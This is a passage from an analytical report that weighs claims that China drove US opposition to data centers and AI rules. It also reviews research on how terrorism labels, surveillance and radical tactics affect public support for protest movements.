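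None of the passages that lawyers and journalists have quoted mentions AI or data centers. Klippenstein inferred from Trump's posts that AI critics were the target, but acknowledged that the department had not identified any specific protests. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) interpreted the same notice as a threat to people protesting the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. That reading is at least as plausible, and the department may have had several movements in mind or none.

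Klippenstein also overstated the duty to notify the government, describing it as covering anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals. Both laws apply only to agents. But the department invited the misunderstanding by mentioning "public demonstrations" and people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". Someone who had never heard of FARA could easily conclude that marching for a cause China also favors was a crime.

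Aaron and Hickey's podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026) described the notice as "unusual", and Wiley thought it might signal more prosecutions. The department has since announced at least two. *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (Department of Justice, 2026) concerns the alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (Department of Justice, 2026) concerns a Chinese citizen whom border officers encountered at Detroit's airport. The department's summaries of the two cases do not mention protests or AI policy, and prosecutors are not known to have charged any AI critic under either law.

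### The best evidence of Chinese interference

China-linked operators secretly tried to stir up opposition to data centers. On the day Cotton sent his letter, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The people behind them probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their instructions in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts on X then posted this material alongside links to real news stories.

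OpenAI found little sign that the campaign had interested real users and no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if people thought critics of data centers were Chinese agents, so its conclusion that the operation failed is more credible than a claim of success would have been. But it could see only what people did with its own product and what they posted in public, and other operations may have used different tools.

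Chinese state media have also criticized American data centers, but openly. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a video from the broadcaster CGTN and articles in China Daily and Global Times that blamed data centers for rising power prices or predicted trouble for them. It points out that China is meanwhile subsidizing its own data centers. That is good evidence of hypocrisy and perhaps of strategy, but it does not show that many Americans watched the video or that Chinese coverage caused their concern about electricity bills.

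### The Singham network and foreign donors

Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai, gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review that the institute cites. The New York Times reported in 2023 that he worked closely with Chinese government media. Singham says he does not act at the Communist Party's direction (The Washington Times, 2026).

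Groups connected to Singham have campaigned against data centers. One of them, the antiwar organization CodePink, published an article in January 2026 that named two Meta sites. But much of the other material the institute quotes is about chip export controls or military uses of AI. Cotton wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". That phrase appears to come from a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news site. A charge sheet is an accusation, and this one was not about American data centers. There may be more to find, because a letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026) cites a June Fox News report that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

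In the second part of the investigation, Lyman counted 21 data center campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party he calls the network's political arm. He associated them with ten moratoriums, one ban and four canceled projects. This is the most specific evidence that the network had an effect, but a party can join a campaign that would have won anyway. The institute's own May report counted at least 54 local moratoriums, so even if the party had caused all ten, most would have another explanation. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that fringe groups may have helped block projects in one or two places but thinks most of the claims fail when examined.

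In his letter, Cotton described a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and said that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. That figure is the largest in the letter and has the least to do with China. The donors include the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, founded by a British businessman. They have supported environmental and other causes for years. A narrower estimate, also in the institute's report, is that 12 groups opposing data centers received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish.

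The institute's clearest example is a grant of about $1.3 million from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That organization later joined more than 230 others in signing a letter that called for a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one 107 days later, and the institute takes that speed as a sign of coordination. Advocacy groups and friendly legislators often coordinate, which is legal. The foundation listed the grant for 2024, and the groups sent their letter in December 2025, so the grant may have had nothing to do with data centers.

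### Foreign accounts and the Utah accusations

Industry groups offered the weakest evidence. *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (Axios, 2026) reports that the groups could not say precisely how many hostile posts came from China or its proxies. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. One was a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, with 44,000 followers. A "Kansas Life" page, also run from Bangladesh, posts similar material. The people running these pages may simply want clicks, and outrage about a local subject is a good way to get them.

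O'Leary claimed to have traced internet addresses to two "cells" in Utah. One was the Alliance for a Better Utah, which he said had received millions of dollars from the Communist Party. Its tax filings showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. The accusation does not seem to have frightened the alliance, which made a fundraising video mocking it and has also sued on behalf of five residents who say officials did not consult them properly about the project.

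Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers but thought China hardly needed them, because the people objecting to data centers were real and their opinions sincere. The experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* were also skeptical of the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

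### How the accusation reached Congress

Industry groups used the accusation in their lobbying, and lawmakers repeated it. The Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes regulating data centers, asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate foreign interference. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who founded a pro-AI political group, said the subject needed "immediate congressional attention". Power The Future, a group that campaigns against environmental organizations, said Guthrie's letter had cited its report on the opposition. The technology trade group TechNet then welcomed Guthrie's request.

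People with an interest in building data centers helped supply the evidence and applauded its use. By the summer they had obtained mainly letters, interviews and promises to investigate. A stronger case would need evidence that a measure passed or failed because of the accusation. Such evidence exists for Britain's protest laws, which a prime minister credited Policy Exchange with helping to draft, and for AETA, where lobbying ended in a new criminal statute.

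Guthrie comes closest to fitting the claim. He has opposed federal limits on data centers and said that Americans "deserve to know who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign" against them, E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reports. But his position came before the accusation, as did that of Bob Latta, who also signed the June letter. *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that both said in March that they expected no imminent action on data center legislation. Maine's governor likewise vetoed a statewide freeze on large data centers in April, weeks before the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its report.

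Opponents of AI rules also make a simpler argument, that restrictions would help China win a technological race. Two Democratic senators used it against the Sanders moratorium. Mark Warner of Virginia called the bill "idiocy", and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First". Neither accused the bill's supporters of working for China, and both could have said the same if Chinese accounts had never posted about data centers. The industry's financial interests are also enough to explain its efforts. Technology companies have considered spending nearly $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and would fight most restrictions even without a foreign enemy.

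The clearest accusation of foreign influence aimed at AI regulation itself concerned a panel that Sanders held in April on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, were Chinese. Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Xue advises China's cabinet, so it was fair to ask whose interests he represented. But Sanders had introduced the moratorium bill a month before the panel, and the kind of international treaty PauseAI wants would be of little use without China. Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate on AI safety. Treating meetings with Chinese experts as a sign of disloyalty would make it difficult to prepare for those negotiations.

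### Tax status and foreign funding bills

Smith's proposal could damage advocacy groups more than a letter could. When asked about it, a Treasury spokesperson said that tax-exempt status was "not a shield for foreign influence". Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the Internal Revenue Service would probably have to call a group a terrorist organization, or accuse it of receiving support from one, to remove its tax-exempt status. An accusation of disloyalty could therefore lead back to a terrorism label. Klippenstein has also reported, citing a homeland security official, that the government was examining Singham under NSPM-7.

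Congress was interested in foreign money before the dispute over AI. In 2025 lawmakers introduced the FRONT Act, which would make certain tax-exempt groups register under FARA if they took funds from a "foreign country of concern", according to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. A hearing on foreign influence in nonprofits followed in February 2026. The data center accusations may give the bill's supporters a new argument, though the bill would presumably not apply to money from the Swiss and British donors who account for much of the funding in Cotton's letter.

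Some people who want more data centers think the accusation is a mistake. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wrote that blaming China for Americans' anxiety about AI was "the surest path to failure". The accusation is also awkward for Guthrie's party because at least two counties in his Kentucky district have passed one-year moratoriums on data centers, and a third county rejected a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition.

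### Voters, Congress and a divided industry

In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). This is strong evidence that talk of traitors and Chinese money had not turned the public in the industry's favor. It is weaker evidence against a chilling effect, because ballots are secret and someone afraid to speak at a public meeting could still vote against the project.

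*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, describes three major federal proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft, has a Republican backer. None had become law by early December. If they fail, the accusation of foreign influence will be only one possible reason, along with lobbying, the race with China and the usual difficulty of passing legislation.

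Trump's position softened somewhat. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He did not mention a conspiracy in either quoted remark. His stated worry about guardrails was competition with China, which suggests that he could stop talking of traitors and still oppose strict rules.

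AI companies do not all want the same policy either. Those that build data centers gain when a moratorium fails, but some developers want Congress to regulate AI models. In the autumn Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Opponents of such rules also make accusations that do not involve China. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accuses safety researchers, donors and AI companies of reinforcing one another's power. Its targets include METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Its main complaint is that a partisan American elite wants to control what people can learn from AI.

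## Experiments and surveys on labels, surveillance and protest

Court records and news reports describe activists, such as the *Blum* plaintiffs, who gave up protesting out of fear, but do not show how many others did the same. Researchers have looked for wider patterns with experiments, surveys and web traffic data. They have rarely tested the effect of calling peaceful activists "terrorists", so much of the evidence comes from studies of violent attacks, milder insults or conflicts in other countries.

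### What the word "terrorist" does to an audience

In *How the Public Defines Terrorism*, Huff and Kertzer (2018) showed Americans descriptions of violent incidents and asked whether each was terrorism. They randomly varied details such as the tactic, the motive and the attacker's identity to estimate how much each one mattered. The type and severity of the violence affected people's answers, but so did the attacker's motive and identity. According to a summary published by LSE (2017), people were more likely to call a bombing terrorism than a hostage-taking, and more likely to use the word for an attacker who wanted to change policy than for one with a personal dispute.

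Motives are often unclear just after an attack, so officials and journalists can influence the public's judgment by suggesting a motive. The Earth Liberation Front often removed that doubt by sending the press a communiqué explaining its political reasons for a fire.

The label may also affect what people want done about an attack. *What Does the "Terrorist" Label Really Do?* (Baele, Sterck and colleagues, 2017) reported "very strong effects" in a randomized experiment with 481 participants. Calling attackers "terrorists" or "Islamists" made people view the violence more negatively and support harsher policies. But the sample was fairly small for comparing several versions of a text, and later research by Feick and colleagues found that the label hardly changed how threatened people felt, compared with an emotional description of the violence.

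*Is terrorism necessarily violent?* (Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter, 2023) suggests a reason for the disagreement. People already associate political violence with terrorism, so the word may add little to a report of a bombing. It could matter more for nonviolent acts, which people don't automatically associate with terrorism.

Jewish Israeli participants read about Palestinians using economic sanctions, legal petitions and illegal construction. Many rated these actions as close to terrorism and thought the security forces would be justified in stopping them. Explicitly calling the actions terrorism mainly affected centrists. Right-wing participants tended to see them as terrorism with or without the label. The pattern was similar among Americans asked about Iran, though their judgments were milder.

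This is the best evidence that the terrorism label can change opinions about people who have used no violence. But the participants were judging a national adversary, in Israel's case after decades of bloodshed. British voters probably feel less hostile toward a retired doctor who joins Extinction Rebellion.

*Message or Messenger?* reports an experiment in China on support for repressing environmental protests. People became more supportive of repression when they read a label describing the protesters as violent criminals. The label had about the same effect whether it came from the government or another source. However, people in an authoritarian state may be careful about expressing sympathy for protesters, and they may have taken the label as a sign of which answer was safe.

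Most of these experiments measured opinions, which are easier to change than behavior. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) tried to measure both. Their final sample was 1,907 people in Britain, who could earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They then read either a neutral or a hostile news-style report about climate activists and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

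| | Neutral report | Hostile report |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the activists' behavior was (0–100) | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of earnings donated | 22.9% | 20.2% |

The hostile report clearly lowered people's opinion of the activists. The difference in donations was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052) and may have been due to chance. The charity was also separate from the activists, and donations to the activists themselves might have fallen further. Neither report used a terrorism label, which could have a stronger effect than ordinary hostile coverage.

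### Labels in real news coverage

The British press gave the climate group Just Stop Oil much hostile coverage. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, counted 1,353 articles that used "eco-zealots" in connection with the group between March 2023 and March 2025. More than half were in the Daily Mail, which used "activists" or "vigilantes" for people who sawed down the cameras that enforce London's charge on polluting vehicles.

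That contrast suggests that the newspaper objected to the cause as well as the lawbreaking. Readers may have similar biases. In a Dutch survey experiment, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that people supported the same protest action more when critics of environmental policy carried it out than when environmentalists did.

Berglund and colleagues also compared random samples of articles from April 2022 and June 2023, and found that the share quoting an activist had fallen by about half. A group that is quoted less often has less opportunity to respond to a label, even if its members are as willing to speak as before.

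Only 16 percent of the public had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil, but press coverage may not be the main reason. Many people would dislike a group that blocked their road even if newspapers described it politely.

Berglund and colleagues conclude that people are much more likely to support criminalizing protest when the question mentions Just Stop Oil. In a 2023 survey, only 29 percent favored prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road. In a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. But the two surveys asked different questions, and some people may have welcomed the sentences because they trusted the judges.

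### Surveillance and reading habits

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* is well known as evidence that surveillance changes lawful behavior. It examined how many people read Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the study covered 48 articles related to terrorism, including those on car bombs, jihad and the Taliban.

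Traffic to these articles fell by nearly 30 percent, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow. It fell further for topics that people in a separate survey considered especially private.

The main difficulty with this method is that interest in terrorism depends on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before Snowden's disclosures, probably sent many people to Wikipedia, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. The larger fall for private topics is harder to explain this way and is the best reason to think that fear played a part.

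Traffic figures also cannot show what readers did instead. Some may have lost interest in the subject, and others may have looked it up somewhere they considered safer. People who avoid an article about car bombs may still join a protest march.

### Why silence is hard to count

Organizers can count the people at a march but not those who stayed home, who may have been afraid, busy or bored. Researchers therefore usually ask people about their fears and intentions. But people who report fear may protest anyway, and those who plan to protest often don't follow through. The most frightened may refuse to answer questions about activism, especially if they think the police could obtain their answers.

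*The impacts of state surveillance on political assembly and association*, by Starr, Fernandez and colleagues, draws on group interviews in 2006 that included activists from 71 social justice organizations. These interviews are more relevant to protest than Wikipedia traffic is, but the activists could not separate the effects of surveillance from those of police violence and prosecutions. This is unsurprising, since the SHAC convictions and the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act also came in 2006. Interviews with existing groups also tend to miss people who have left and groups that have closed.

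More recent accounts have similar limits. Romero (2026), in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, describes hearing "alarming stories" from protesters and civil society groups around the world since becoming a United Nations special rapporteur in 2024. These stories justify investigation, but they may not be representative, because people who have suffered from surveillance are the most likely to contact a UN official about it.

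### The survey of Extinction Rebellion's subscribers

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*. They surveyed 1,375 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list in the winter of 2024–25. About a third reported having been under surveillance at some point, and 13 percent had been arrested.

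The researchers asked whether people planned to take lawful action, such as signing petitions or joining approved marches, or disruptive action that broke the rules, such as blocking roads. They looked for links between these plans and the repression people had experienced, the repression they expected, and how repression made them feel.

People who had experienced more repression were more willing to take disruptive action. The relationship was moderate (standardized coefficient 0.30) after the researchers accounted for past participation and beliefs about the movement. Expecting repression was linked to fear, which was associated with less willingness to take such action, but also to anger and contempt, which were associated with more.

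Among these subscribers, fear had no measurable relationship with plans for lawful action. It seems to have discouraged roadblocks but not petitions or marches. Extinction Rebellion UK summarized the research as showing a "chilling effect" among fearful people who had never been arrested, but that term is misleading for people deterred only from breaking the law, because a chilling effect is a reduction in lawful action.

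However, the survey cannot show that fear has no effect on lawful protest. The researchers invited 160,103 subscribers, and fewer than 1 percent were in the final sample. The median age in the sample was 63, so the results are weak evidence about school pupils or people worried about their careers. The survey also probably missed people whom the police had frightened out of the movement, since they would have stopped reading its emails.

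It is also uncertain whether arrest emboldened people, as it appeared to. People who were already willing to block roads were more likely to get arrested, and the researchers questioned everyone only once. Following the same people before and after an arrest would be a better test.

### Whether tougher laws reduce attacks or protest

There is little reliable evidence on whether the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act reduced attacks. Even a sharp fall after it became law in November 2006 would be hard to attribute to the Act, because the Operation Backfire arrests had begun less than a year earlier and a jury had convicted SHAC's leaders that March. Those cases removed experienced activists and showed others that existing laws could bring long sentences. Counts of attacks also differ so much between datasets that the answer could depend on which one is used.

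A better test would compare crimes against animal businesses with sabotage of logging or construction companies, which the Act generally did not cover. The Act might have been the reason for a decline after 2006 if only the crimes against animal businesses fell, but probably wasn't if both fell equally.

The effect of Britain's newer protest laws is also unclear. *The global criminalisation and repression of climate and environmental protest* (2025) argues that new laws, arrests, surveillance and vilification together deter protest and make it seem illegitimate. If they do, which is plausible, it is hard to tell how much a label contributes on its own.

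Two groups stopped their most disruptive protests after the government began toughening the law. Extinction Rebellion paused disruption of the public in 2022, and Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive campaign. Just Stop Oil said it had won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. Prison sentences may also have contributed to its decision, but the group had an obvious reason to declare victory instead of admitting that.

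Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues note that some climate activists have turned to secret sabotage to avoid punishment. A count of public protests would show this as a decline in activism, although they had moved to tactics more likely to attract a terrorism label.

### The radical flank effect

A violent or disruptive group can affect how people see others who share its cause. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the group increases support for the cause's moderates, and negative if it reduces that support. Ron Arnold assumed a positive effect when he accused the Sierra Club of gaining from sabotage.

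Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one, which was always described the same way. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers.

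The second experiment used climate groups. In its radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| | Support for moderates when the other group was peaceful | Support for moderates when the other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, support for the moderate group rose by a small amount, about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical animal rights group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. The radical group's tactics increased support for the moderates, while giving that group more extreme aims had little effect.

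Contrast seems to explain the result, because people thought the moderate group was less radical after reading about the radical group's use of stones and entrails. The design encouraged that comparison by presenting the two groups one after the other. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were one. A terrorism label applied to a whole cause might have that effect, but the experiments did not test this.

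### Just Stop Oil and later experiments

Social Change Lab, which studies protest, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 it surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

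A United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks, so someone who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change in general. Social Change Lab replied that if the conference explained everything, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been linked to greater support for climate policies, and it was not. That is a reasonable answer, but it does not rule out other differences between people who noticed the protests and people who didn't.

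An earlier survey, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, found that support for climate measures did not fall after the group's April 2022 campaign against oil depots. The survey had a similar weakness, since people who already cared about the climate were the most likely to have heard of the group.

A much larger experiment in France found no benefit for moderates. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

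Smaller experiments have produced less gloomy results:

- Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruption made people dislike the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).
- Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that people judged activists who obstructed the public harshly but did not become less supportive of their demands.
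- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical wing increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American one with 455, it only reduced support for the radicals.

Nearly all of these researchers agree that extreme tactics make the group using them less popular. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports the same result from six experiments on causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The effect on moderates is small or absent, and the French result deserves the most weight because of its size and representative sample. Moderates therefore have little reason to expect to benefit from someone else's violence.

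### What is missing for AI groups

None of these protest experiments used AI activists. In the closest recent research, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that politicizing AI reduced the potential for mobilizing people over it. They did not test protest tactics or terrorism labels, but their result raises the possibility that accusations about "doomers" and traitors discourage people by making AI seem like a partisan fight, even if nobody feels afraid.

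The radical flank findings may not transfer well to AI safety either. Social Change Lab suspects the positive effect is strongest in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. About nine in ten of the British adults it surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are much smaller and have similar names, so many people could confuse PauseAI, which obeys the law, with Stop AI, which padlocks doors.

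Researchers could test the effect of an extremist label fairly cheaply. They could give people the same account of a lawful PauseAI march, with and without an official calling the marchers extremists, and ask whether they would attend such a march or support banning it. Adding a third version that mentions the attack on Altman's home would help separate the effect of the label from that of the violence.

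### How strong the evidence is for each link

The evidence that labels stigmatize activists is moderate. Experiments in several countries suggest that hostile descriptions lower people's opinion of activists or increase support for repressing them. The evidence is weaker for the effect of an American or British official calling a peaceful group terrorist, and the donation experiment suggests that people's behavior may change less than their opinions.

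**The evidence that surveillance silences people is moderate for private reading and weak for protest.** Penney's results are hard to explain without some role for fear. The best data on activism come from people who stayed in a movement, and their fear was linked to less lawbreaking but not to less lawful protest. Surveys of people who had left would be more informative but are harder to find.

The evidence that silence affects policy is very weak. No study described here measured whether lost speech changed a law. Silence would matter only if the missing protests would have made a difference, which is uncertain. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements suggesting that protest rarely changes policy without favorable public opinion and political allies.

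Just Stop Oil's campaign shows how unpredictable the effects of protest can be. British newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 that August, after coverage of the group had surged. The protests probably helped put licences on the political agenda. But over the same summer, public opinion moved against the group's demand, most likely because the Conservative government was campaigning for new licences. Opinion had moved back by early 2025.
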